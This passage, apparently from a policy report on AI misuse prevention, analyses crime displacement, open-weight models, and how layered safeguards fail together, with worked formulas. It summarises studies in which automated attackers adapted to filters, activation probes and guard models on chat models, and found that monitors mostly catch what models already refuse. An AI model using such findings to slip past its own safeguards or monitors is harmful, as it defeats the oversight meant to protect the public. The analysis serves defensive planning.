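Liability has no effect on a company that nobody can sue. San Francisco's missing defendant is one example, and the operators who ignored the case may be others, since a judgment against them is much easier to win than to collect. The developer of an open-weight model may be a large company with ample assets, but a hobbyist who removes the model's safeguards and posts the result under a false name is hard to find and not worth suing. Making reputable companies liable could push some users to suppliers that the courts can't reach.

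Liability can also deter too little when the harm would exceed a company's worth, because the company can lose only what it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of enabling an epidemic that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $5 million. If it considers only its shareholders' money, it won't spend $20 million on a safeguard that would remove the danger, even though the safeguard would be worth five times that to everyone else.

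Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers could demand better safeguards before covering a company. American nuclear operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident, but the law also caps what they owe. Law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award extra damages in smaller AI cases that could easily have been catastrophes, so that a company pays for the risk while it still has the money. This only works if a smaller case comes first, and an offender's first successful biological weapon might cause a catastrophe. For weapons, laws that require safeguards and DNA screening in advance are better than claims for damages afterwards.

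## Estimating how much misuse moves elsewhere

A teenager who loses his nudify app, a hacker whose AI account is banned and a pirate who loses his bank can all look for another supplier, much as American card fraudsters moved online when chip cards arrived. The harm a control prevents depends on how many of them find another supplier and how much damage they then do. Criminologists have studied this kind of displacement for decades, though mostly for crimes such as burglary and street drug dealing.

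### What the reviews found

*Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational measures. These contained 574 observations, each a test for one type of displacement or diffusion. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%.

The 26% measures how often displacement appeared, not how much of the blocked crime moved. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* explains that two reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" displacement, so a small shift counted as much as a large one. Thirteen of the studies had enough data to compare the crime a measure prevented with the crime that appeared nearby. When crime did move to another place, less moved, on average, than the measure prevented.

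Later reviews of policing are also reassuring. One pooled 16 studies of policing in particular places and found that crime fell significantly in those places. It also fell slightly in the surrounding areas, but not by a statistically significant amount. Another pooled 20 studies of larger areas and found no significant displacement or diffusion. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* describes a British neighbourhood programme whose evaluators checked 383 surrounding zones and found signs of displacement in 2% of them and of diffusion in 23%.

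Offenders' accounts help explain these results. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars, 43% said they would look for another target if something prevented a burglary. Some of the others took it as bad luck and gave up for the day.

### Why software may be different

The reviews mostly measured how much crime moved from one street to the next. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing breaks down Guerette and Bowers' observations by what the offender might have changed.

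| What might change | Share of observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 47% | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 24% | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 14% | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 9% | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 5% | 36% | 16% |

Place was the only row in which diffusion was more common than displacement. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 28% of observations and diffusion in 17%. Switching from one AI model to another is a change of method. Only 9% of the observations covered changes of method, and few of those evaluations could measure them reliably.

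Distance may also be less of an obstacle online. A burglar knows the streets around his home, and moving to a new district takes time and exposes him to unfamiliar risks, whereas another image generator may be one search away. *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime* (Ife, Davies and colleagues, 2019) proposes defining an online place by its location, state and function. If function determines which places are close together, a nudify app's neighbours are all the other tools that undress people in photographs, wherever their servers are.

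The older studies may also have missed some offenders who moved online. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing warns that displacement can be undetectable when offenders switch to crimes that police records capture poorly, such as internet fraud.

A change of method doesn't have to cancel the benefit. Bowers, Johnson and Hirschfield studied a scheme that blocked access to the backs of houses. After a while, burglars used front doors and other ways in more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

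### Steering locks on some cars or all of them

If a measure protects only some targets, offenders can switch to the others. *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft* (Webb, 1994) compares countries that introduced these locks in different ways.

West Germany required anti-theft devices on new cars and on all but the slowest new motorcycles from July 1961, and gave owners of existing vehicles until June 1962 to fit them. Manufacturers chose a lock that stops the steering from turning. Thieves took 20% fewer motor vehicles in 1963 than in 1960, and thefts per registered vehicle kept falling for several years. Researchers' earlier estimate that the locks cut car theft by 63% was wrong, because they had unknowingly compared a total that included motorcycles with one that didn't.

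The British government's agreement with manufacturers covered only new cars, starting in 1970. Thieves took 42% more vehicles in 1973 than in 1969. In the researchers' sample, new cars' share of thefts fell from 20.9% to 5.1%, while the risk to older cars nearly doubled.

Displacement from the British locks explains at most about two-fifths of the rise in thefts of older cars. Suppose there were 100 thefts in 1969 and 142 in 1973. If new cars had kept their share, thieves would have taken 29.7 of them in 1973 instead of 7.2, so the locks blocked about 22 thefts. Thefts of older cars rose by about 56, so most of that rise would remain even if every blocked thief took an older car. The calculation is rough because it applies the sample's shares to the national total, and we can't tell from it whether all 22 thefts moved or only a few.

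West Germany's coverage had a gap too. By 1980, mopeds and motorcycles made up 70% of its vehicle thefts. The slowest mopeds needed no lock, and a thief could lift the front wheel of a locked motorcycle and push it away. When motorcycle theft later fell after a helmet law, thieves didn't return to cars. Webb thinks this supports the idea that the sudden, universal introduction of steering locks on cars had broken a habit of car theft among young people.

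A safeguard on one company's newest model is like the British locks. Other companies' models and the open-weight models that people have already downloaded are like the older cars. But old cars eventually wear out, while a downloaded model will work as well in ten years as it does today, although it will fall behind newer ones.

### Hijackers and metal detectors

Terrorists have stronger motives than car thieves, who may give up when a theft becomes awkward. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley reviewed five studies and found that tighter airport security, including metal detectors, reduced hijackings by about six per measurement period, according to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime research. Four of the five studies used data from 1968 to 1988, so the result may not apply to airports today.

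A group that wants hostages can take them somewhere without a metal detector. The economists Walter Enders and Todd Sandler found that assassinations and hostage-takings other than hijackings increased after airports installed the detectors. Some of that increase may have had other causes, since terrorist groups and their aims also changed in those years.

Whether displacement makes people safer depends on how much harm the new attacks do, as well as how many there are. In *Analyzing Crime Displacement & Diffusion*, Guerette calls displacement benign when the new crimes are fewer, less serious or less damaging to the community, and malign when it makes matters worse. Suppose each hijacking endangers 100 people and each kidnapping endangers two. If ten kidnappings replaced six hijackings, there would be four more attacks, but the number of people in danger would fall from 600 to 20.

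The difference in harm between an attack and its substitute matters most for weapons. Someone who can't obtain DNA for a virus may use a gun or a home-made bomb instead. The displaced attack might kill people, but it couldn't start an epidemic. DNA screening can therefore prevent most of the expected harm even if nearly everyone it stops goes on to attack in some other way.

### After MrDeepfakes closed

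On 28 April 2025 the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and a week later MrDeepfakes shut down, saying that a critical service provider had withdrawn. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treat the two events as one shock and examine what happened on three other sites: the anonymous forum 4chan and two they call Website A and Website B to avoid advertising them.

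The study uses a *synthetic control*, a weighted mix like the one Cunningham, Finlay and Stoecker made from other states. For Website A, the researchers combined other sections of the same site, weighted so that the mix followed the deepfake section's weekly posts up to 28 April. They estimate the effect as the gap between the mix and the section's actual posts after that date.

To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, the researchers repeated the calculation for each of the other sections as if it had been the one affected. They then ranked all 27 sections by how much worse the match became after 28 April. If nothing special had happened to the deepfake section, it would have had a 1 in 27 chance (3.7%) of ranking first.

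| Site and section | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Posts | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, AI-generated | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, fakes | Posts | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, celebrities | Posts | −65 | 8 of 48 |
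| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The 4chan result is among the weakest, though it looks the most dramatic. With only ten sections to compare, the section would rank first by chance one time in ten. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, so the comparison begins while the site was still recovering. The section is relevant, because 86% of a sample of its opening posts asked for sexual fakes, often of girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

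Website B's results depend on how users label their posts. Some of the growth under "AI-generated" may have come from people who would previously have used "celebrities" or "fakes".

Website A has clearer rules about what belongs in its deepfake section, but activity there began to rise above the estimate in mid-March, about six weeks before the House vote. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that users anticipated the American law or were reacting to the UK's Online Safety Act, which had a compliance deadline on 16 March. When they moved the start of the test to that date, the average gap in posts barely changed, at 763 a week, but the break from the earlier pattern became much sharper. MrDeepfakes' closure in May can't have caused growth that began in March, but better image tools might have.

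The sizes of the sites also make it hard to explain Website A's growth as a simple migration from MrDeepfakes. MrDeepfakes had 1,880 contributors and 48,734 posts over about seven years, or roughly 134 posts a week. Website A's extra 737 posts a week are more than five times that. Website A also had about 2,560 extra newly active contributors over 23 weeks, more than MrDeepfakes ever had. Some may be the same people returning after a break, since the study counts anyone who hadn't posted for two months as newly active. MrDeepfakes may also have been busier than average just before it closed, and some of its viewers may have started posting. But most of Website A's growth probably didn't come from MrDeepfakes.

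The design doesn't measure the total, either, because it leaves out the activity lost when MrDeepfakes closed. Suppose MrDeepfakes had been getting 300 posts a week, and its former users accounted for 100 of Website A's extra 737. If the rest of the growth would have happened anyway, and nobody went to a fourth site, the closure would have cut the total by 200 posts a week, even though Website A showed the same increase.

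Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the shock mainly redistributed activity instead of suppressing it. Their data make a large drop on the surviving sites very unlikely, which suggests that passing the law was not enough on its own. They don't show what share of MrDeepfakes' activity moved. The data also end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to remove images within 48 hours and a year before the first prison sentence under the Act, so they provide little evidence about the effect of enforcing the law.

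### Taking down DDoS-for-hire services

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for as little as a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of a game or disrupt an online exam. Like nudify apps, they let unskilled people do harm cheaply. Researchers can also count the attacks regardless of who sells them, which gets them much closer to the total.

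The FBI seized 15 booter domains in December 2018. Within three days, one of the services had a new domain among the world's million most popular, according to *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019). In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied a larger campaign with two waves of seizures.

| | December 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Services seized | 48 | 11, nine of them for the second time |
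| Services that returned | 25 | 11 |
| Median time to return | 19 hours | 42 hours |
| Attacks worldwide | Down 20–40%, for six weeks at most | No clear change |

The seized services that returned got 80–90% fewer visits than before, but attacks recovered, mostly through smaller new booters. The two largest services, which accounted for more than half of the attacks that booters reported, had survived both waves. Visits to the seized services alone would therefore overstate how much the police had damaged the trade. An AI company that measures only the traffic on its own service could likewise overestimate how much misuse it has prevented.

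Even a 20–40% fall lasting the full six weeks prevents only as many attacks as normally occur in 1.2 to 2.4 weeks. The seizures may have prevented even fewer, because attacks often dip around Christmas.

The researchers also ran the warning page that replaced the seized sites, which let them watch visitors look for alternatives. About 75% of the internet addresses they recorded were used to visit only one seized site, and the rest were used to visit more. Addresses don't correspond exactly to people, and some visitors surely went to services that were still running. But many customers may have known only one supplier, so familiarity seems to matter online too.

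British police tried to directly influence customers of booters, which are services that sell denial-of-service attacks. In 2018 they spent a few thousand pounds on search adverts warning that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for about six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect disappeared soon after the adverts ended. By 2023, forum users no longer commonly claimed that booters were legal.

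Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a blog post about the research, argues that it would be a win if booters became niche services for committed criminals instead of casual tools for teenagers. That seems right, provided the committed criminals don't do correspondingly more damage. Achieving this would also take persistence. The Hacker News (2026) reports that police were still running the operation in April 2026, when they seized another 53 domains.

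### Open-weight models as the way out

An offender who runs an open-weight model on his own computer escapes most of the controls that AI companies operate. The important questions are how much worse that model is than a company-hosted one and how much trouble it takes to use.

The gap between open-weight and closed models is small. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that on 3 December the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

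If these gaps persist, a safeguard on a closed model delays an offender by about three to seven months. As with staged release, the delay helps more in cybersecurity than in biology. It hardly matters for deepfakes, because freely available models can already make convincing ones.

Benchmark scores don't measure how hard it is to switch to an open-weight model. The largest ones need expensive servers, which offenders must buy or rent from a company that could cut them off. Smaller models run on ordinary computers but are weaker, and forum users found open-weight models slow and disappointing. Someone working at home may therefore be using a model well over three months behind the best ones. An extortion group can afford a server, but a teenager who wants one picture is more likely to try another app than to install a model.

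These costs are falling. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task.

The argument for restricting such models is that nobody can recall them after release, so a dangerous one remains available to every offender whom other companies later turn away. Releasing one therefore makes many other layers of defence less effective, and the developer suffers little of the resulting harm.

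Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models can backfire. If people lose legitimate access and have no supervised alternative, he expects them to use informal channels or providers outside Western rules, where nobody can audit what they do. He points to a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips, and to a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that their staff used prohibited AI tools. He also argues that poorer countries would lose one of the few ways they have to build on advanced AI without depending on foreign companies.

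These examples show that people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels the benefit. An employee's secret use of a chatbot to write a report is little evidence of what someone who wants to make a weapon would do. The argument about poorer countries is stronger because it concerns harm to lawful users, which occurs even if the restriction works perfectly.

Gomes would prefer to put controls in the chips, for example by limiting large computing jobs unless there is proof of what they are running. This could restrict a modified model in a data centre, but it would do little about small models on existing home computers. He acknowledges that older hardware is a problem.

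Offenders can also get around a national restriction by using another country's models. Raschka put the best American open-weight model about six months behind the leading closed models, so it was about three months behind Kimi. If only the United States banned new open-weight releases, offenders could keep using Kimi, and the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading closed models wouldn't change. If only China banned them, the gap would eventually widen from three months to about six. If both did, the gap could keep growing unless somebody else released a comparable model.

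A narrow agreement between countries looks more defensible than a general ban on open-weight models. Countries could ask developers to test a model before release and withhold its weights if it gives substantial new help with weapons. Most open-weight models would remain available, and the restriction would cover those that could be disastrous if the wrong person had access for even a few months. It would do nothing about deepfakes, because the models used to make them have already been released.

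### Calculating the net effect

The net effect is the harm a layer prevents after subtracting the harm that moves. If it blocks *B* attempts, a share *m* of them move, and each one that moves does *h* times as much harm as the original would have done, then

net effect = *B* × (1 − *m* × *h*)

Suppose a layer blocks 600 attempts, 40% of them move elsewhere, and those do 70% as much harm there. The layer then prevents as much harm as 600 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 432 of the original attempts would have caused. This result depends a good deal on the assumptions.

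| Share that moves | Alternative does 30% as much harm | 70% as much | 100% as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 564 | 516 | 480 |
| 40% | 528 | 432 | 360 |
| 80% | 456 | 264 | 120 |

Even when 80% of blocked attempts move elsewhere, the layer prevents most of the harm if those attempts do much less harm there. The layer increases total harm only when *m* × *h* is more than 1, where *m* is the share of blocked attempts that move and *h* is the harm a moved attempt does relative to the original. Because *m* can't exceed 1, this requires moved attempts to be more harmful than the originals. If 100 blocked attempts all moved and each did 20% more harm, they would do as much harm as 120 original attempts.

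The value of *h* can also change. If an open-weight model does 70% as much harm today and catches up in six months, the net effect in the example falls from 432 to 360, even though the safeguard works as well as before. A company that calculates the benefit only at launch will overstate it later.

*B* should count only the blocked attempts that would have done harm, because a blocked attempt may be one of 20 by the same person, and some would have failed anyway. Diffusion raises the estimate. If news of the control also deters people who would have made 50 equally harmful attempts elsewhere, the 432 becomes 482.

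The hardest number to estimate is *m*. Street evaluations compare crime before and after a measure in the protected area, the surrounding area and a similar area that the measure doesn't affect. AI companies could do something similar with shared records of banned offenders. If one company bans 200 people and others recognise 50 of them within a month, at least 25% have moved. The true share could be much higher, because nobody sees those who switched to running an open-weight model at home.

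### Questions that predict displacement

An analyst often has to choose a value for *m* before any such data exist. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says displacement depends mainly on how motivated offenders are, how well they know the alternatives and what opportunities are within reach. In its guide to *Understanding Your Local Displacement Potential*, it advises combining these general ideas with a close study of the specific problem. For AI misuse, the evidence suggests asking the following questions.

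| Question | Less harm will move if | More harm will move if |
|---|---|---|
| Why does he do it? | He acts on a whim or out of curiosity | He lives off the crime or has a lasting cause |
| What else does he know how to use? | He knows one app or seller | He already uses several |
| How good is the next best tool? | It is clearly worse, or needs skill and equipment | It is nearly as good and just as easy |
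| How much does the control cover? | Every supplier of the thing he needs | One company, or only new products |
| Can a blocked supplier return? | It needs months to replace what it lost | It needs only a new domain name |
| What would he do instead? | Something much less harmful | The same thing, or something worse |

For an extortion group refused by a single AI model, nearly every answer falls in the right-hand column. The teenager is harder to place, because he has a weak motive but many apps to choose from. An app store could learn more about users like him by removing all nudify apps in one country first, then comparing visits to nudify websites there with visits in similar countries.

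## Combining layers that may fail together

A teenager who finds another nudify app may still have trouble sharing the picture, because the social platform can take it down. Every layer lets some offenders through, so the standard advice is to use several, which engineers call defence in depth. The argument is that if two layers each miss 10% of attempts, only 1% will get past both.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) takes the argument further with ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If their failures are independent, meaning that one safeguard's failure makes the others no more likely to fail, all ten fail together only once in ten billion. If they all fail in the same cases, the chance stays at one in ten, and nine of them add no protection. The paper is about making AI systems safe, but the arithmetic is the same for misuse. *Data Governance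 for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that everyone recommends layers without saying how much protection a layer adds.

### The joint-failure formula

Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of attempts that two layers miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if the failures are independent and 1 if both layers miss exactly the same attempts. The share that gets past both is

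*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term multiplies the two layers' miss rates, and the second corrects for correlated failure. If each layer misses 10%, the square root is 0.09. With ρ = 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| ρ | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
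| 0.25 | 3.25% | 67.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | None |

At ρ = 0.5, the second layer still stops nearly half of the attempts that the first one misses, so it may well be worth having. But more than five times as many attempts get through both layers as the multiplication predicts.

Dung and Mai conclude that a less reliable safeguard can be more useful than a more reliable one if it fails in different cases from the other layers. Suppose a company replaces the second layer with one that misses 30% of attempts but fails independently of the first. The pair then misses 3% of attempts instead of 5.5%.

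Two layers can fail together even if they work in different ways, because some offenders are more skilled than others. Suppose 80 out of 100 attempts are clumsy and each layer stops all of them, while each layer stops half of the 20 skilled attempts, independently of the other. Each layer misses 10 attempts. Both layers miss five of the same attempts, compared with one if their failures were independent across all 100. This corresponds to a correlation between their failures (ρ) of about 0.44.

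*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes the same point about AI models. Two models can agree more than chance would predict just because both get the easy questions right and the hard ones wrong. Similarly, swapping one filter for another may not help if the offenders who get through are good at getting past filters in general. Adding a layer that requires something else of them, such as a genuine laboratory address, would help more.

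### Locks, lights and burglar alarms

Burglary research provides some data on combinations of defences. *The effectiveness of burglary security devices* (Tseloni, Thompson and colleagues, 2016) used Crime Survey for England and Wales data on 37,416 households, from 2008/09 to 2011/12, to calculate how many times lower the risk of burglary was with each set of devices than with none.

Households with no security devices made up 4.9% of the sample but 36.6% of those burgled, about 7.5 times their share. For households with window and door locks, the ratio was 0.59. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives a protection factor of 12.5.

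On their own, outdoor lights had a factor of 3.0, door locks 2.8 and door chains 2.1. Window locks had a factor of 6.6, but this wasn't statistically significant. If devices work independently, their factors should multiply. For example, if one device cuts the risk to a third and another cuts it to a half, together they should cut it to a sixth. Tseloni and colleagues instead compared combinations with the sum of the individual factors, which would give a fifth in this example, and found that combinations protected homes "more than additively". The last column below multiplies the individual factors.

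| Devices | Measured factor | If the devices were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Window and door locks | 12.5 | 18 |
| Window locks, outdoor lights | 18 | 20 |
| Window and door locks, door chain | 32 | 38 |
| Window and door locks, outdoor lights | 34 | 55 |
| Window and door locks, outdoor and indoor lights | 49 | About 190 |
| Window and door locks, outdoor lights, burglar alarm | 16 | 50 |

Every combination in the table did worse than it would have if its devices failed independently. The gap is modest for window and door locks, equivalent to a ρ of about 0.15. Households with both locks and both kinds of light had about four times as many burglaries as the multiplication implies, but they were still far safer than households with any single device.

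These comparisons are rough because only 14 of the burgled households had that four-device combination, and people who buy good locks may differ from their neighbours in other ways that affect their risk. The survey also recorded which devices people had, but not whether they used them.

More devices didn't always help. The average protection factor rose from 2 for one device to 12 for two and 27 for three, but then barely changed, at 30 for four and 29 for five. An alarm alone had a factor of 0.9, slightly worse than no device, and homes with locks, outdoor lights and an alarm had about half the protection of homes with just locks and outdoor lights.

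An alarm might attract burglars by suggesting that there is something worth stealing. Some people may also have bought one after an earlier burglary, so a risk that was already there could be wrongly attributed to the alarm. Tseloni, Thompson and Tilley suggest in *Conclusions* that cheap alarms go off by mistake so often that neighbours ignore them. In France, alarms did protect houses, but alarms alone didn't protect flats. An alarm needs somebody to respond to it, just as an AI company's monitoring system needs somebody to review what it flags.

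The same researchers describe burglary as a series of hurdles. The burglar has to choose a neighbourhood and a house, get in and take something, and a security device can deter him, keep him out or interrupt him. Thompson, Tseloni and Tilley (2018), in *Which security devices reduce burglary?*, find locks combined with lights particularly effective, which suggests that it helps to combine devices that work in different ways. The survey supports this only weakly, because adding a door chain to window and door locks gave nearly as much protection as adding outdoor lights, even though a chain keeps burglars out in much the same way as a lock.

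### Seven safeguards on one model

Safeguards around the same AI model may have more in common than physical defences such as a lock and a lamp. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards, including text filters, probes that read the model's internal activity, and a guard model (a second AI model that judges requests and answers). Automated attackers adapted to each safeguard as they tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests.

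Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three meanings of "failing together", which earlier work had often confused.

| What fails together | Question | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| The same harmful request | Can an attacker who adapts to each safeguard get the same answer past both? | No pair overlapped measurably more than the control |
| The same message | Do both safeguards miss an identical prompt? | Four of the seven changed almost nothing |
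| The whole system | What gets past all the layers running together? | More than separate tests predicted |

The joint-failure formula applies to identical messages. A company can't use it to predict what an attacker will achieve against the whole system, because the attacker can adapt to the combination of layers.

The control was the same attack run repeatedly against the model with no safeguards. Different runs succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The highest correlation between any two safeguards was 0.65, too close to the control to count as a difference. But the safeguards weren't independent, since both correlations are far from zero. About 71% of the overlap arose because some requests were easier to get answered than others, whichever safeguard was in place. Pairs that included the guard model had correlations near zero, but mainly because the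 guard model blocked so much that few successful attacks were left to compare.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested safeguards in combination. None of the four pairs did better than its stronger member alone. The six safeguards other than the guard model together let through 57% of attacks, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone. The expected figure, based on testing the safeguards separately, was 47%, so combining them gave less than half the expected improvement. With the guard model added, all seven let through 2%, but the guard model alone let through only 3%.

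A different kind of automated attacker got past the guard model 19% of the time, with about a thirtieth of the search effort. A company that had tested the guard model against only the first attacker would have badly overrated it and might have dropped the other layers. The guard model needed a second strong layer alongside it, but most of the other six were too weak to fill that role.

The layers also blocked far more harmless requests than expected. Based on the refusals when each safeguard was tested separately, the combined system should have refused 60 of 100 harmless requests. It refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused by itself. The model with no safeguards refused 8%. Some safeguards alter the prompt or the model's instructions, so they can cause new refusals when they run together.

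These tests used only single messages and two small models from 2023, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7b. No company could sell a general assistant that refused 83% of harmless requests, so the figures are probably a poor guide to current commercial systems. The case for testing the assembled system is stronger, because testing the layers separately made the system look more secure and less prone to refusing than it was.

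In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) uses newer models and finds that the model already refuses most of what monitors catch, and that stacking monitors helps little.

A filter's overall catch rate can overstate how much protection it adds to the model's own refusals. Suppose a model refuses 900 out of 1,000 harmful requests. A filter also catches 900, but the model would have refused 850 of those. The filter catches only 50 of the 100 requests that the model would answer, so its catch rate on those requests is 50%, not 90%.

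### Separate companies, shared weaknesses

A second filter from another AI company may still fail when the first does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares forecasts by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models on 568 yes-or-no questions. Their errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, perhaps because the models learned from much of the same text. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a study of programs written by twelve models. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent.

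Forecasting and programming differ from spotting misuse, and some of the overlap may again come from hard questions. Still, a company shouldn't assume that another developer's filter misses different attempts until it has tested both filters on the same ones.

One event can also remove several layers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that a developer that releases a model's weights loses monitoring, account removal and output filters all at once. For this risk, the three count as one defence. The same review traces several weaknesses in DNA screening to the software's reliance on resemblance to known hazards. A second program that works the same way would share those weaknesses, but a check on the customer would not.

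### Different steps, parties and information

A sensible rule is to prefer layers that act at different steps, use different information and are run by different parties. For AI systems that plan with a learned model of their surroundings, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly recommends safeguards with partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one bad sensor or mistaken belief doesn't defeat them all.

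Layers at different steps of a crime help because the offender needs different things at each step. A jailbreak that gets him advice from a chatbot won't get him a delivery from a supplier. Involving several parties helps because one company's mistake or cost-cutting doesn't disable the others' defences.

| Misuse | Layers with different weaknesses | What could still defeat several of them |
|---|---|---|
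| A teenager's deepfake | App-store removal, the app's own filter, removal by social platforms | A model on his own computer and a private group chat |
| Intrusion by an extortion group | Model safeguards, software updates, limits on staff accounts | An employee with wide access who helps the group |
| A biological weapon | Model safeguards, DNA sequence checks, customer checks | A scientist with a real job and a plausible project |

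For biological weapons, some further layers work regardless of who the offender is or how he got his materials. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists antiviral drugs that work against many viruses and measures to reduce the spread of disease indoors. These don't stop an attack, but an offender can't get round them with a convincing research proposal. They would also help in a natural outbreak.

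European payments are a test of the rule about information. Under EU law, customers generally have to confirm an electronic payment in two ways, such as with a password and a phone. EBA (2025), the European Banking Authority's summary of a joint report with the European Central Bank, says this check still works against the kinds of fraud it was meant to stop, but criminals increasingly manipulate customers into making the payment themselves. The value of fraud rose from €3.5 billion in 2023 to €4.2 billion in 2024, although it stayed at about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

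A password and a phone are separate pieces of evidence, but as Payment Expert (2025) explains, they can confirm only who is making the payment, not whether somebody is deceiving the customer. A fingerprint would have the same weakness. A check on the account receiving the money might catch the fraud, because it doesn't depend on what the customer believes.

### One stolen identity, many checks

Separate organisations can also rely on the same false information. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* describes North Korean workers who got remote jobs with help from people in the United States. The scheme used 68 stolen American identities to defraud 309 US businesses, an average of more than four businesses per identity. Security Affairs' *Arizona woman sentenced for aiding North Korea in U.S. IT job fraud* adds that the workers often got the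 jobs through staffing agencies, and that people in the scheme sent false documents to the Department of Homeland Security at least 100 times.

Each employer made its own hiring decisions, but a good stolen identity could work on one after another. Someone trying to make a weapon might likewise use one stolen identity to open an AI account, pass a bank's checks and order DNA. Different parties control these steps, so the defence plan meets two of the rule's three conditions, but its layers still share a serious weakness.

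The remedy is to include checks that an offender can't defeat with a convincing passport alone. A supplier can examine the DNA sequence, and it can phone the laboratory on a number it found independently, not the one on the order form. An AI company can monitor the account's activity after sign-up. None of these checks is infallible.

Sharing information can also make defences more likely to fail together. If AI companies share a list of banned offenders, a new offender will pass that check at every company that uses it, and a mistaken entry can shut a lawful user out of all of them. Companies can reduce the harm from mistaken entries by treating a match as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

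### What each layer costs lawful users

Identity checks can also hurt people who never use the service. Fortune (2025) reports that the North Korean scheme created false tax liabilities for the people whose identities it used, and that one victim was denied unemployment benefit. As more companies collect passports to verify identity, thieves have more places to steal them and more services where they can use them.

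Extra layers can also block more lawful users. If two filters each wrongly block 1% of them, together they block 1% if they block the same people and about 2% if their errors are independent. Filters that use different information may therefore catch more offenders but also block more lawful users.

Where a second layer acts can matter more than how independent it is of the first. Suppose a service has a million lawful users and 100 offenders, and each layer misses 10% of offenders and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful users it checks. The first layer, a filter, stops 90 offenders. The table compares three possible second layers, assuming that wrongful blocks are independent and that offenders can't avoid the later step.

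| Layer | Offenders stopped | Lawful users blocked | Lawful users blocked per offender stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First filter | 90 | 10,000 | 111 |
| Second filter for all users, ρ = 0.5 | 4.5 | 9,900 | 2,200 |
| Second filter for all users, independent | 9 | 9,900 | 1,100 |
| Independent check at a later step that 1% of lawful users reach | 9 | 99 | 11 |

Making the second filter independent of the first halves the number of lawful users blocked per offender stopped. Moving the second check to a step that few lawful users reach cuts that number by a further 99%. Checking DNA orders blocks fewer lawful users per offender stopped than adding another filter to biology questions, because fewer lawful users order DNA than ask about biology.

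A wrongful block at the later step may do more harm, since a refused DNA order can delay an experiment for weeks, while a refused question may delay a student by a few minutes. In this example, the later check would still do less total harm to lawful users than the independent second filter, unless each of its wrongful blocks did more than 100 times as much harm as one of the filter's.

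## Ranking the interventions and checking the result

Checking DNA orders blocks fewer lawful users than adding another filter to biology questions, but it doesn't necessarily prevent more harm. Anyone with a limited prevention budget needs to estimate both the harm prevented and the number of lawful users blocked. An analyst can roughly estimate the harm prevented from five numbers, provided they also record how good the evidence for each number is.

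### A score for each layer

The harm that a layer prevents in a year is

*N* × *c* × *s* × (1 − *d*) × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts, *c* the share of them that the layer covers, *s* the share of covered attempts it stops, *d* the share of stopped attempts that reappear elsewhere, and *H* the harm of one offence. If displaced offences do less harm than the originals, *d* should be smaller.

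An attempt here means one person's effort to commit one offence, however many requests they type, so a model's refusal rate can't be used in place of *s*.

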